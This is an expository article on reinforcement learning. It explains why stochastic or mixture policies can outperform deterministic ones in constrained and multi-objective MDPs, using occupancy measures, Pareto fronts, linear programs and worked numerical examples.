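# Deterministic and Stochastic Policies in Constrained and Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning

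## What is a policy, and what does it mean to constrain one?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called an agent learns to act by trial and error. It takes an action, observes what follows, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward in future. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. A deterministic policy always picks the same action given the same input, while a stochastic policy gives each action a probability and draws one at random. When the agent has a single reward to maximise, the difference hardly matters, because some deterministic policy always does at least as well as any stochastic one. But when the agent has to balance several goals, or earn reward while keeping some other quantity within a limit, a stochastic policy can do better than every deterministic one.

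Many problems involve competing goals. Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, mentions a government that wants to limit the spread of a virus while maintaining economic productivity, and autonomous car software that must balance safety, efficiency and comfort. Constrained reinforcement learning maximises one quantity and sets limits on the others. Multi-objective reinforcement learning treats every quantity as a goal and studies the trade-offs between them. Both fields use the same mathematical model.

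### The Markov decision process

A Markov decision process (MDP) models a sequence of choices. At each step, the agent observes the current state and picks an action, the process moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward. Given the current state and action, the probability of each possible next state does not depend on earlier history. A full description of an MDP lists the states, the actions, the transition probabilities, the rewards, and the probability of starting in each state. The classical results are simplest when there are finitely many states and actions.

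Many problems have no natural last step, so the rewards need some weighting if their sum is to stay finite. The usual device is a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1. The return of a run is

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where rₜ is the reward at step t. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 counts for 0.9 if it comes one step later and for about 0.35 if it comes ten steps later. A steady reward of r at every step adds up to r/(1 − γ), which is 10r.

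The same policy can produce different returns on different runs, since the transitions are random and the policy may be random too. The value of a policy is its expected return, the average over all possible runs, each weighted by its probability. A policy with a value of 10 may return 10 on every run, or 0 on half of its runs and 20 on the other half.

### Kinds of policy

Policies differ in whether they use randomness and in how much information they use. A stationary policy uses only the current state, while a memory-based policy may also use the time or the history so far. *Multi-objective Markov Decision Process* (Feinstein, Kováčová and colleagues, 2026) keeps these two distinctions separate, which is useful because memory can sometimes replace randomness.

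Suppose a robot repeatedly passes the same fork in the road. If it always goes left, its policy is deterministic and stationary. If it tosses a coin at every visit, its policy is stochastic but still stationary, since the odds never change. If it alternates between left and right, its policy is deterministic but memory-based, since it has to remember which way it went last time. If it tosses a coin once before setting out and then goes the same way for the whole run, it uses a mixture policy, which draws one of several deterministic policies at random before the run starts and follows it throughout. An observer of a single run would see nothing random in the robot's choices under this policy.

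Markovian policies fall between those that use only the current state and those that use the full history. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, calls a policy Markovian if it may depend on the current state and the time step but on nothing else about the past. Such a policy needs very little memory, whereas one that uses the full history may be hard to store and deploy, as Grand-Clément notes. Stationary deterministic policies are the simplest to implement. There are finitely many of them, one for each way of assigning an action to every state, so an MDP with ten states and three actions has 3¹⁰, or 59,049. Stationary stochastic policies form a continuum because their probabilities can vary continuously.

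### Why one reward never calls for chance

A basic theorem about MDPs is that some deterministic, stationary policy is optimal when there are finitely many states and actions and the objective is the expected discounted return from a single reward. The agent therefore can't increase this return by choosing actions at random or by using memory of the past.

Choosing actions at random does not help the agent. Suppose that, in a given state, the agent already knows how much reward it can expect from each possible next state onward. Each action's score is then its expected immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state. The score of a random choice is the average of the actions' scores, weighted by the probability of choosing each action, so it cannot exceed the highest score. If three actions score 4, 7 and 5, choosing between the first two with equal probability scores 5.5,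 which is worse than taking the action that scores 7. Randomising is harmless only when the agent chooses among actions that tie for the best score.

This argument took the later values as known. The Bellman optimality equation supplies them by requiring that the best value V\* of each state s be consistent with the best values of its successors:

V\*(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) [ r(s, a, s′) + γV\*(s′) ]

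Here the sum runs over the next states s′, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of reaching s′ after action a in state s. Grand-Clément's proof treats the right-hand side as a function that takes a guess at the values and returns a new guess. When the function is applied to two different guesses, the largest gap between the results is at most γ times the largest gap between the originals. Repeated application therefore drives every guess towards the same solution, and the equation has exactly one. An agent that takes a maximising action in each state earns V\* from every starting state.

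A policy with memory cannot do better. Suppose such a policy runs for one step from state s, then stops and receives a final reward equal to V\* of the state it has reached. Whatever its history, its expected return is again an average over actions, so it is at most V\*(s). The same bound holds for any number of steps before the final reward. Discounting shrinks that reward towards zero as the number of steps grows, so the policy's expected return without it is also at most V\*(s).

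The theorem requires a best action to exist. With infinitely many actions, there may always be a better one, so none is best. Feinstein and colleagues point out that randomising gives no real advantage even then, because it does not create a maximum.

### Several rewards at once

In a multi-objective MDP, the reward is a vector with one number for each objective. A policy's value vector contains its expected discounted return in each objective.

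A very small example is enough to show most of what can happen. Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014), in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, adapted it from White (1982), in *Multi-objective infinite-horizon discounted Markov decision processes*. There is one state, to which the process always returns, and there are three actions:

| Action taken at every step | Reward per step | Value vector with γ = 0.9 |
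|---|---|---|
| a₁ | (3, 0) | (30, 0) |
| a₂ | (0, 3) | (0, 30) |
| a₃ | (1, 1) | (10, 10) |

With a single state, a stationary deterministic policy always repeats one action, so the table covers all three such policies. The values come from the formula for a steady reward, which multiplies each number by ten.

One policy dominates another if its value is at least as high in every objective and strictly higher in at least one. A policy with value (10, 10) would dominate one with value (10, 5), but neither it nor a policy with value (30, 0) would dominate the other, because each is higher in one objective. A policy that no other policy dominates is Pareto optimal, and the value vectors of all such policies make up the Pareto front. All three policies in the table are Pareto optimal when compared only with each other, so none is simply the best.

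Whether a policy is on the Pareto front depends on which policies it is compared with, because a wider class may contain one that dominates it. *Simple Strategies in Multi-Objective MDPs* (2019) therefore defines two fronts for the same MDP, one for deterministic stationary policies and one for policies in general.

Szepesvári's post discusses Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, the conjecture that everything we mean by goals amounts to maximising the expected sum of one scalar signal. If we could always combine the objectives into one such reward within the same MDP, the theorem would apply, and no agent would ever need to randomise.

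Roijers and colleagues describe when such a rewriting is impossible or unattractive. The weights may be unknown at planning time. For example, a public transport system may trade commuters' time against pollution, but the price of pollution credits changes daily, and computing a new plan every day may be infeasible. People may also be unable to state the weights, for instance when a new train line would obstruct a beautiful view. Even when the weights are known, users' preferences may not be a weighted sum. The combined score is then not the sum of the scores at each step, so the standard methods, which rely on that sum, don't apply.

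The proof of the theorem does not extend to vectors either, because it relies on finding the largest number in each state, and a set of vectors may have no largest member. White proposed a version of the Bellman equations whose unknowns are sets of undominated vectors, but *A Counterexample and a Corrective to the Vector Extension* (2023) shows that these equations can fail under White's own assumptions. They do hold in some special cases, such as MDPs with deterministic transitions, or if one adds a class of policies with memory. Feinstein and colleagues identify a related difficulty with the policies they study, which ignore earlier history. If one picks an attainable vector separately for each starting state, there may be no single policy of this kind that achieves them all. With only one reward, the same policy achieves the best value from every starting state.

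### Constraints, and how they pick a point on the front

A constrained MDP also has several rewards, but it gives them different roles. In Szepesvári's formulation, the agent looks for a policy π that solves

maximise V₀(π) subject to Vᵢ(π) ≥ θᵢ for i = 1, …, n

where V₀ is the expected return to be maximised, the other Vᵢ are the expected returns under constraint, and the θᵢ are their thresholds. Work on safety more often speaks of costs. *Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Hybrid Action Spaces* (2026) uses what is now the standard form, in which the expected discounted cost must not exceed a limit d. The two versions are equivalent, since a cost is a reward with its sign reversed. A policy that meets every constraint is feasible. The constraint applies to an average over runs, and limits on what may happen in a single run are a different matter.

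The definition does not specify which policies are allowed. Szepesvári allows policies that use the full history and choose actions at random, while the paper on hybrid action spaces considers only stationary stochastic policies. Allowing only deterministic policies changes the problem, even if the constraints stay the same, and may change the solution.

A constraint also differs from an objective. Roijers and colleagues stress that a policy that violates any constraint ranks below every policy that satisfies them all, however much reward it earns. Unlike in an unconstrained MDP, there may also be no single policy that is best from every starting state. Szepesvári gives a two-state MDP in which the best stationary policy depends on the probability of starting in each state.

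Still, the two kinds of problem are closely connected, because setting a threshold is a way of choosing a point on the Pareto front. Take two objectives, and let π maximise the first return among all policies whose second return is at least θ. If another policy were strictly better in both, its second return would also be at least θ, so it would be feasible and would beat π on the first return, which contradicts the choice of π. Therefore π is weakly Pareto optimal, meaning that no policy is strictly better in both objectives.

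The solution is guaranteed to be only weakly Pareto optimal because policies can tie on the first return. If the example had a fourth action with rewards (1, 0.5), repeating it for ever would be worth (10, 5). With θ = 5, a₃ and the new action would then both reach 10, the highest feasible first return among policies that repeat a single action, but a₃ would have the higher second return. Emmerich and Deutz (2018) warn in *A tutorial on multiobjective optimization* that such ties can produce dominated solutions. Breaking ties in favour of the higher second return makes the solution Pareto optimal in the full sense.

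Conversely, every Pareto-optimal policy solves the constrained problem for some threshold, whatever the shape of the front. If the policy has returns (v₁, v₂) and the threshold is θ = v₂, any feasible policy with a first return above v₁ would dominate it. No such policy can exist, so the Pareto-optimal policy solves the constrained problem at that threshold.

Optimisation theorists call this the ε-constraint method, and Ogunleye, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *A Homotopy Continuation Framework for Constrained Multiobjective Optimization*, count it among the classical ways of reducing several objectives to one. In reinforcement learning, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Discovery of Pareto Front for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, train a few policies for fixed weights and then use this method to fill the gaps between them, maximising one return subject to thresholds on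 the others. *Divide and Conquer* (2024) shows that solving a suitable constrained MDP can find a Pareto-optimal policy in a chosen region, using a reward designed to exclude dominated solutions.

In the original three-action example, the best choice under a stationary deterministic policy depends on the threshold θ for the second objective. At θ = 0 it is a₁, worth (30, 0). For 0 < θ ≤ 10 it is a₃, worth (10, 10). For 10 < θ ≤ 30 only a₂ is feasible, and for θ > 30 no action is feasible.

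If the threshold is 12, equivalent to 1.2 per step, the policy that repeats a₃ just misses it, earning 10 on the second objective. The agent must fall back on a₂, which earns 30 on the second objective, 18 more than required, but nothing on the first. If the agent could randomize or count its steps, how much of that surplus could it convert into first-objective return, and what would happen to the guarantee the constraint was meant to provide?

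## Why does allowing randomness make the achievable trade-offs convex?

The agent can convert the whole surplus, one unit for one, by tossing a biased coin before it starts. Suppose it repeats a₁ for the whole run with probability 0.6 and a₂ with probability 0.4. Its value vector is then

0.6 × (30, 0) + 0.4 × (0, 30) = (18, 12)

This meets the threshold of 12 exactly and earns 18 on the first objective, where the best stationary deterministic policy earned nothing. But the threshold holds only on average, because six runs in ten earn nothing on the second objective.

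The same method works for any two policies. If an agent follows one policy with probability λ and another with probability 1 − λ, its value vector lies on the line segment between theirs, and varying λ from 0 to 1 reaches every point on that segment. A set is convex if it contains the whole segment between any two of its points, so allowing mixtures of any policies makes the achievable set convex in every MDP.

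We learn little from this argument about the shape of the set or how to search it. An agent could mix any of the infinitely many policies that use memory or are themselves random. It is also unclear whether the agent has to remember the result of its toss. Both issues become much simpler if we describe a policy by how the agent spends its time when following it, instead of by its action probabilities.

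### The occupancy measure

Fix a policy and a start distribution μ, where μ(s) is the probability of starting in state s. The policy's occupancy measure ν gives the discounted share of time that the agent spends on each pair of state and action:

ν(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ Pr(Sₜ = s, Aₜ = a)

The sum runs over all steps t = 0, 1, 2, …, and Sₜ and Aₜ are the state and action at step t. The factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to 1. (Some authors, Grand-Clément among them, leave it out, and their entries add up to 1/(1 − γ).)

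In the one-state example with γ = 0.9, a policy that draws a₁ with probability 0.6 and a₂ with probability 0.4 at every step has shares of 0.6 and 0.4. A policy that alternates between the two actions, starting with a₁, has shares of about 0.53 and 0.47, because earlier steps carry more weight.

The shares are all one needs to know in order to calculate the returns. Let rᵢ(s, a) be the expected immediate reward for objective i after action a in state s, averaged over the possible next states. Then

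Vᵢ = Σ ν(s, a) rᵢ(s, a) / (1 − γ)

where the sum runs over all pairs. This expression is linear in ν, so if one occupancy measure is a weighted average of two others, its value vector is the same weighted average of their value vectors.

Not every table of shares is possible, because the agent can't spend time in a state without getting there. The time it spends in a state s′ has to satisfy

Σₐ ν(s′, a) = (1 − γ) μ(s′) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) ν(s, a)

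where the last sum runs over all pairs (s, a). The left side is the total share of time in s′. On the right, the first term accounts for runs that start in s′, and the second for arrivals from elsewhere. A fraction P(s′ | s, a) of the time spent on (s, a) flows into s′ one step later, when it counts for γ times as much. There is one such flow equation for each state, and every policy satisfies them all, including policies that use the full history.

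The converse also holds. Take any table of non-negative numbers that satisfies the flow equations, write ν(s) for the total share of state s, and define a stationary policy by

π(a | s) = ν(s, a) / ν(s)

In states with ν(s) = 0 the choice of action is irrelevant, since the agent never goes there. Szepesvári's *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* proves that this policy reproduces the table we started from. By definition ν(s, a) = π(a | s) ν(s), and substituting this into the flow equations leaves

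ν(s′) = (1 − γ) μ(s′) + γ Σ ν(s) Pπ(s′ | s)

where Pπ(s′ | s) is the probability of moving from s to s′ under π. This is a system of linear equations with one unknown for each state, and discounting guarantees that it has exactly one solution. The shares of time that the agent actually spends in each state under π solve the same system, so they must equal the ν(s).

Every policy, however much memory it uses, therefore has the same value vector as some stationary policy. For example, the alternating policy and the stationary policy that draws a₁ with probability 0.53 at every step both have a value vector of about (15.8, 14.2). The two match only in their expected discounted totals from the given start distribution. They produce quite different action sequences, and their outcomes may vary from run to run by different amounts.

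### A polytope with deterministic corners

The possible occupancy measures are the solutions to finitely many linear constraints, namely the flow equations and ν(s, a) ≥ 0, and no share can exceed 1. They therefore form a polytope, a bounded shape with flat faces and finitely many corners, like a triangle or a cube. A corner is a point that does not lie between two other points of the shape.

The corners are the occupancy measures of the stationary deterministic policies. To see that each of these policies gives a corner, suppose its occupancy measure ν lay strictly between two others. Since neither of the others can be negative, both would have to be zero wherever ν is zero. They would therefore be positive only for actions that the deterministic policy takes, and by the uniqueness argument above, both would equal ν.

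In the other direction, suppose that a stationary policy randomises in some state y that the agent visits. Denardo, Feinberg and Rothblum (2008), in *On Occupation Measures for Total-Reward MDPs*, show that one can "split" the policy at y, meaning that its occupancy measure is a weighted average of those of simpler policies, each of which always takes one particular action in y and matches the original policy in every other state. The original policy's occupancy measure is therefore not a corner, because it is an average of other points.

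Every point of a polytope is a weighted average of its corners, and returns are linear in ν, so every value vector is the same weighted average of the value vectors at the corners. This gives the theorem that Grand-Clément proves for objectives that share the same transition probabilities: the set achievable by all policies, with any amount of memory and randomness, is the polytope spanned by the value vectors of the stationary deterministic policies. Stationary stochastic policies achieve every point in this polytope, so they have the same Pareto front as all policies.

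In the example, the achievable set is a triangle with corners (30, 0), (0, 30) and (10, 10), and the Pareto front is the side that joins the first two. The policy that repeats a₃ is Pareto optimal among stationary deterministic policies, but not once randomness is allowed, because choosing between a₁ and a₂ with a fair coin is worth (15, 15). Some deterministic policies aren't corners of the achievable set. For example, a fourth action worth (12, 12) would fall inside the triangle.

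Convexity also makes weighted sums more useful. When the achievable set is a polytope, as Grand-Clément shows, every Pareto-optimal policy maximises some weighted sum of the objectives with positive weights. But policies with different trade-offs may maximise the same sum. In the example, (18, 12) is optimal only when the objectives have equal weights. With weights of one half, every point on the front from (30, 0) to (0, 30) scores 15.

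### The constrained problem as a linear program

Thresholds do single out a point, and they fit neatly into this description, because a limit on an expected return is a linear inequality in ν. The constrained MDP becomes

maximise Σ ν(s, a) r₀(s, a)

subject to the flow equations, ν(s, a) ≥ 0, and Σ ν(s, a) rᵢ(s, a) ≥ (1 − γ) θᵢ for i = 1, …, K

This is a linear program, a type of optimisation problem for which fast and reliable solvers exist. Once the solver has found ν, the agent obtains its policy by dividing ν(s, a) by ν(s).

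For the running example, let x₁, x₂ and x₃ be the shares of the three actions. With the threshold of 12, the program is to maximise 3x₁ + x₃ subject to 3x₂ + x₃ ≥ 1.2, with non-negative shares that add up to 1. The solution is x₁ = 0.6, x₂ = 0.4 and x₃ = 0. Each unit of share given to a₃ lowers the best attainable objective by one unit.

Solving the linear program takes much less computation than searching through the deterministic stationary policies. The MDP with ten states and three actions has 59,049 such policies, but its linear program has only 30 variables, ten flow equations and one inequality for each threshold. The program is also exact, because it optimises over all policies, including non-stationary ones.

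### Averaging policies and averaging action probabilities

The agent can randomise by drawing a policy once before the run, or by drawing an action at every step. In the one-state example, both methods give (18, 12) with the same probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. With more than one state, the probabilities usually have to differ between the two methods to give the same result, and using one method's probabilities for the other can be a serious mistake.

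Grand-Clément gives a small example of this. The agent starts in s₀, and the only reward is in a final state G. From s₀, a₁ leads to s₁ and a₂ leads to s₂. From s₁, a₁ leads to G and a₂ leads to a bad final state B. From s₂, a₁ leads to B and a₂ leads to G. Always taking a₁ reaches G through s₁, and always taking a₂ reaches G through s₂, so both policies are optimal. A mixture policy that draws one of them at the start also reaches G on every run. But if the agent instead averages their action probabilities, taking each action with probability ½ in every state, half of its runs end in B.

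Averaging the action probabilities fails because each policy has a bad action in a state it never visits, and the average gives these actions as much weight as the good ones. The policies never take these bad actions, so they get no weight when we average the occupancy measures instead. The stationary policy that matches the mixture therefore randomises only in s₀, and always takes a₁ in s₁ and a₂ in s₂.

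The same example shows why the linear program uses shares of time as its variables. If x, y and z are the probabilities of taking a₁ in s₀, s₁ and s₂, the agent reaches G with probability xy + (1 − x)(1 − z). The products make this much harder to maximise than a linear function, and longer problems multiply more probabilities together. Grand-Clément knows of no linear program whose variables are the action probabilities.

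Even when two policies differ in a single state, the probabilities need adjusting. Suppose a robot in a room either waits or leaves for good at each step, with γ = 0.9. If it always waits, it spends all its discounted time in the room. If it leaves at once, it spends a share of 0.1 there. If it tosses a fair coin at every step until it leaves, its share of time in the room, q, satisfies q = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 × q, which gives q = 2/11. Half of this time goes to waiting and half to leaving, so each action has a share of 1/11.

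Denardo and colleagues give a formula for the equivalent mixture. The weight on the policy that always takes a given action in the state is the share of time the randomised policy spends taking that action there, divided by the share of time the always-take-it policy spends in the state. For the robot, "always wait" gets a weight of (1/11)/1 = 1/11 and "always leave" gets (1/11)/0.1 = 10/11. Tossing a fair coin at every step is therefore equivalent, in expected discounted time, to waiting for ever on one run in eleven and leaving immediately on the rest. To match an even mixture of the two policies, a robot that tosses a fresh coin at each step must wait with probability 10/11. The per-step probabilities differ from the mixture weights because the robot has to toss again each time it waits, but not after it leaves.

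Both constructions reach the same achievable set, so the choice between them is practical. With a mixture policy, the agent randomly picks one policy at the start and has to remember which one it picked. A stationary stochastic policy doesn't require this memory, but the agent may have to choose actions at random repeatedly.

### How little randomness is enough

An optimal policy rarely needs much randomness. A linear program with an optimal solution has one at a corner of its feasible region, where the number of positive variables is at most the number of constraints, not counting non-negativity. With n states and K thresholds, there are n + K constraints. If the agent visits every state, each state needs at least one action with a positive share, which leaves at most K positive shares for additional actions. So the agent needs to randomise in at most K states. With one threshold, it needs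 to randomise in at most one state, between two actions.

In *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints*, Ross (1989) proved the bound of K states for long-run average reward. The result covers MDPs with finitely many states and actions in which every stationary deterministic policy eventually settles into a single group of states that it keeps revisiting. For discounted rewards, Feinberg and Shwartz (1996) proved in *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* that some optimal stationary policy uses at most K more actions than a deterministic one, even when the set of states is countably infinite.

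Even with few extra actions, the agent may randomise infinitely often, because it can keep returning to the same state. Feinberg and Shwartz therefore prove a second result, in which the agent stops randomising after a finite number of steps. Until then, its choices may depend on the time as well as the state. The randomness adds at most K actions, and so does the dependence on time.

With K constraints, a mixture policy needs at most K + 1 stationary deterministic policies. This bound also comes from Feinberg and Shwartz. Denardo and colleagues strengthened the result by showing that the policies can be ordered so that each differs from the next in exactly one state. With one constraint, an agent therefore needs only two deterministic policies that agree in every state but one.

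Their method for finding such a mixture works by peeling off one deterministic policy at a time:

1. Pick any deterministic policy that uses only actions with a positive share of time.
2. Give it the largest weight that leaves no share negative once its contribution has been subtracted. This uses up at least one action in some state.
3. Switch to a remaining action in that state, and repeat until no state has a choice left.

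Some policies on the list may receive zero weight. In one of their examples, two states never lead to each other, and a policy tosses a fair coin in each. The equivalent mixture gives weight ½ to each of two policies that differ in both states, and zero weight to the policy between them on the list.

*Optimal policies for constrained average-cost Markov decision processes* (González-Hernández and Villarreal, 2009) shows that with K average-cost constraints, in a very general class of state spaces, there is an optimal "convex combination" of at most K + 1 deterministic policies. Here "convex combination" means averaging the policies' action probabilities, not drawing one policy before the run. The theorem assumes that no single next state ever has a positive probability, so it doesn't apply to any MDP with finitely many states, including the example in which averaging sent half of the runs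 to B.

### Walking along the front

Solving the constrained linear program gives one point of the front. Solving it for many thresholds, or solving an ordinary MDP for many sets of weights, gives only a sample of points. The whole front can be computed exactly, however, because it consists of flat pieces between finitely many corners.

Li, Ju and Shroff (2024), in *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?*, find the exact Pareto front for discounted rewards by moving from corner to corner. They prove that policies at neighbouring corners differ in only one state, except in MDPs with special numerical coincidences. Their algorithm first solves a single-objective MDP with some choice of positive weights, which gives one corner of the front. It then evaluates every deterministic policy that differs from the current one in a single state, discards those that others dominate,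 and finds the faces of the polytope that meet at the current corner. It follows the faces that belong to the Pareto front to new corners and repeats the procedure there until it finds no more.

The search finds the whole front because edges on the front connect all of its corners. The polytope spanned by the values of a corner's policy and the policies that differ from it in one state has the same faces at that corner as the full achievable set, so the algorithm can find those faces without looking at distant policies. The algorithm takes one round per corner on the front.

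With two objectives, the corners are nearly enough to determine the front, since joining neighbouring corners with straight lines gives the rest. Recovering the front from its corners is harder with three or more objectives. Li and colleagues show an MDP with four states, three actions and three objectives in which one corner is connected to the rest of the front only by a single edge, and every two-dimensional face that meets at that corner contains dominated points. Drawing surfaces through all the corners would therefore give the wrong front.

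In the paper's experiments, the algorithm recovered every face of the front in MDPs with five or eight states, five to seven actions and three objectives. These problems are small but already hard to solve by brute force. With eight states and seven actions there are 7⁸, or 5,764,801, stationary deterministic policies, but only 48 of them differ from a given policy in exactly one state. The method requires full knowledge of the transition probabilities and rewards, and it can't be fast if the front has a huge number of corners.

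Li and colleagues also assume that the agent may start in any state. This rules out the failure in Grand-Clément's example, where each policy was optimal only because it never visited the state in which its action was bad. If the agent can start anywhere, the policies at the corners of a face must choose optimal actions in every state for the objective weights that pick out that face. Averaging their action probabilities then gives another policy on the same face, though generally not at the same point as a mixture of those policies in the same proportions.

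Luo and Pappas (2026), in *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*, obtain a similar result for long-run average costs under Ross's single-group condition. Neighbouring corners again differ in one state, and the agent can reach any point on the edge between them by randomising in that state alone. Their closed-form formula for the required probability accounts for how often each policy visits the state, as in the robot example.

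Their application is a sensor that reports on a moving system over an unreliable wireless channel. Each transmission uses energy, but the receiver's estimate gets worse the longer it goes without an update. For any fixed penalty per transmission, the best policy is to transmit once the time since the last successful update reaches some threshold. The corners of the front are therefore threshold policies, and evaluating successive thresholds traces the front without solving any MDP. When transmissions succeeded with probability 0.3, one threshold was optimal for every penalty between 108.7 and 178.1, so a search over penalties in that range would keep finding the same policy. When the penalty instead rose nonlinearly with the transmission rate, the best policy lay on an edge of the front, where the sensor has to randomise between two neighbouring thresholds.

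### When the objectives have different dynamics

This argument requires the objectives to share the same transition probabilities, as they usually do when they are different rewards within one environment. But an agent might want to do well in several possible environments without knowing which one it is in. The same policy then has a different occupancy measure in each environment, and the recovery formula may give a different stationary policy for each, so a single stationary policy may not match all of the occupancy measures.

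Grand-Clément shows how this can break convexity. There are two environments, γ = ½, and the agent keeps choosing between a₁ and a₂ until it finishes. In the first environment, a₁ finishes the task for a total reward of 1, while a₂ earns nothing and leaves the agent where it was. In the second the roles are reversed, and finishing is worth 4. An agent that takes a₁ with probability x at every step has the value vector

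(2x/(1 + x), 8(1 − x)/(2 − x))

As x goes from 0 to 1, this traces a curve from (0, 4) to (1, 0). The curve isn't straight, so it isn't a convex set. For example, no stationary policy achieves (½, 2), the midpoint of the endpoints.

With memory the agent can do better. If it takes a₂ first and then a₁, it finishes at once in the second environment and one step late in the first, which is worth (½, 4). The reverse order is worth (1, 2). The first policy dominates "always a₂", the second dominates "always a₁", and the Pareto front for all policies is the straight line between (½, 4) and (1, 2). The stationary policy with x = ½ is worth about (0.67, 2.67), well below the point (0.75, 3) on that line. Memory helps here because an agent still in the same place after one action knows which environment it is in, and a stationary policy can't use that information.

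The achievable set of all policies remains convex, since a coin toss before the run still averages the returns in every environment. The agent doesn't have to remember the toss. At each step it can work out how likely each policy in the mixture would have been to choose the actions taken so far, and weight the policies' action probabilities accordingly. Grand-Clément shows that this gives the same distribution over runs as the mixture. So allowing memory restores convexity, although the agent may have to keep track of its whole history.

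However, convexity no longer makes the problem easy. Even maximising the plain average of the returns in two environments is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. A similar difficulty arises when the objectives have different discount factors, because each factor has its own flow equations. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* cites a theorem, proved by Eugene Feinberg in 2000, that with m states and 2m − 1 constraints, each with its own discount factor, it is NP-hard to check whether the constraints can be met.

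## What is lost when the policy must be deterministic?

If the agent may not randomise, it loses every point that only a mixture can reach. A finite MDP has finitely many stationary deterministic policies, so the set they achieve is a scatter of separate points. In the running example, the triangle shrinks to its three corners, (30, 0), (0, 30) and (10, 10), and an agent that wants some other trade-off has to settle for one of these. (Memory, or a continuous range of states, can make up for some of the loss.)

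### Gaps and dips

The scatter has gaps, because no deterministic policy achieves the trade-offs between neighbouring points. It may also have concave regions, which are stretches of the front that lie below the straight line joining points on either side. For example, a₃ is on the Pareto front for deterministic policies, but its returns of (10, 10) lie below the line from (30, 0) to (0, 30), because they add up to 20 and the returns on the line add up to 30.

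Some compromises lie above the line. If a₃ gave a reward of (2, 2) per step, its value would be (20, 20), and the front would bulge outwards there. There would still be gaps between the three points, but no dip. The difference matters when searching for policies, because a dip contains a policy that the most common search method can't find, while a gap contains none.

### Why weighted sums miss the dips

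That method gives each objective a weight and maximises the weighted sum. Let the first objective have weight w and the second 1 − w, with w between 0 and 1. The three policies then score

a₁: 30w  a₂: 30(1 − w)  a₃: 10

The scores of a₁ and a₂ add up to 30, so the higher of them is at least 15 whatever w is. Thus a₃ always scores at least 5 below that, and no choice of weights selects it.

The same argument works in any MDP. Suppose a policy has value vector p, and some point q on the segment between two other policies' value vectors is higher than p in every objective. Then q has a higher weighted sum than p for all weights that are non-negative and not all zero. Since q is an average of the two endpoints, its weighted sum is the same average of theirs, so at least one endpoint has a weighted sum at least as high as q's, and therefore higher than p's. The same proof works with three or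 more objectives, where q may be an average of more than two points.

Roijers and colleagues describe a mining company that can send its equipment to one of three sites. Two sites each contain a different mineral, and the third contains both in smaller amounts. The owner may prefer the third because it partly satisfies clients with different interests. If the third site's value vector lies below the line joining the other two, however, it would not earn the most money at any prices for the two minerals. Expressing the owner's preference then requires a nonlinear scalarisation, because no weighted sum would rank the third site first.

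If a weighted sum describes what the user wants, the user loses nothing by missing the policies in the dips of the Pareto front, since the problem is then an ordinary MDP with one reward. Roijers and colleagues conclude that the full front is needed only when the user wants several policies to choose from later, the user's preferences may be nonlinear, and stochastic policies are ruled out. If stochastic policies are acceptable, the policies that weighted sums find are enough, because mixing them produces the rest of the front.

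Deep Sea Treasure, a standard test problem for multi-objective learning, has a version with a concave front. An agent steers a submarine towards one of several treasures and receives a reward of −1 for every step. The more distant treasures are worth more. If each extra step adds more treasure value than the step before, then any fixed weights that make one extra step worthwhile also make every later step worthwhile. A weighted sum therefore selects only the nearest or the farthest treasure.

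Shah and Jeewa (2025), in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, ran a learning algorithm on this version with eleven weightings. They compared it with Pareto Q-learning, which keeps track of undominated vectors and needs no weights. The two converged to similar hypervolumes, the area between the solutions found and a fixed reference point, although Pareto Q-learning converged much faster. But hypervolume isn't very sensitive to missing compromises. In the running example, with (−20, −20) as the reference point, a₁ and a₂ alone cover an area of 1,600, and adding a₃ raises it only to 1,700.

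### What a tighter limit costs

A constraint can select a policy in a dip. With a threshold of 8 on the second objective, a₃ is the best deterministic choice, though no weighted sum would choose it. The constrained problem still suffers from the gaps, as the best first return at several thresholds shows:

| Threshold θ on the second return | Best first return, any policy | Best first return, stationary deterministic | Loss |
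|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 30 (a₁) | 0 |
| 1 | 29 | 10 (a₃) | 19 |
| 8 | 22 | 10 (a₃) | 12 |
| 10 | 20 | 10 (a₃) | 10 |
| 12 | 18 | 0 (a₂) | 18 |
| 20 | 10 | 0 (a₂) | 10 |
| 30 | 0 | 0 (a₂) | 0 |

The best first return that a stochastic policy can achieve is 30 − θ, where θ is the threshold. If the policy must be deterministic, the best first return falls in steps, from 30 to 10 as soon as θ rises above 0, and from 10 to 0 as soon as θ rises above 10. The loss is therefore greatest just after a drop, and it shrinks as θ approaches the second return of the best deterministic policy.

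Mixing policies prevents such drops. If the agent tosses a fair coin to choose between the best policies at two thresholds, the mixture meets the threshold halfway between them and earns the average of their first returns. The best return at the halfway threshold is therefore at least this average, and other odds give the corresponding result at other thresholds in between. So when the agent may randomise, the graph of the best return against the threshold never dips below a straight line between two of its points, which rules out a sudden drop partway along.

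If the second objective measures safety, these drops make it hard to judge how much a limit reduces the first return. Suppose a regulator raises the limit from 10 to 10.1. An agent that may randomise loses 0.1 of its first return, but a deterministic agent loses all 10, while its second return rises from 10 to 30, far more than the regulator required. When the limit is 20, lowering it to 10 would raise the deterministic agent's first return from 0 to 10. Someone who moved the limit by only a few units would see no change and might conclude that it does not reduce the first return at all.

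### A constraint on a single decision

In *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, Szepesvári works through a constrained MDP in which the agent has only one real decision to make. There are two states, left and right. In the left state the agent can stay or move right, and in the right state it can only stay. One reward is to be maximised, and the average of the other must be at least 0:

| Step | Reward to maximise | Constrained reward |
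|---|---|---|
| Stay on the left | 0 | 0 |
| Move from left to right | 1 | −1 |
| Stay on the right | 1 | 1 |

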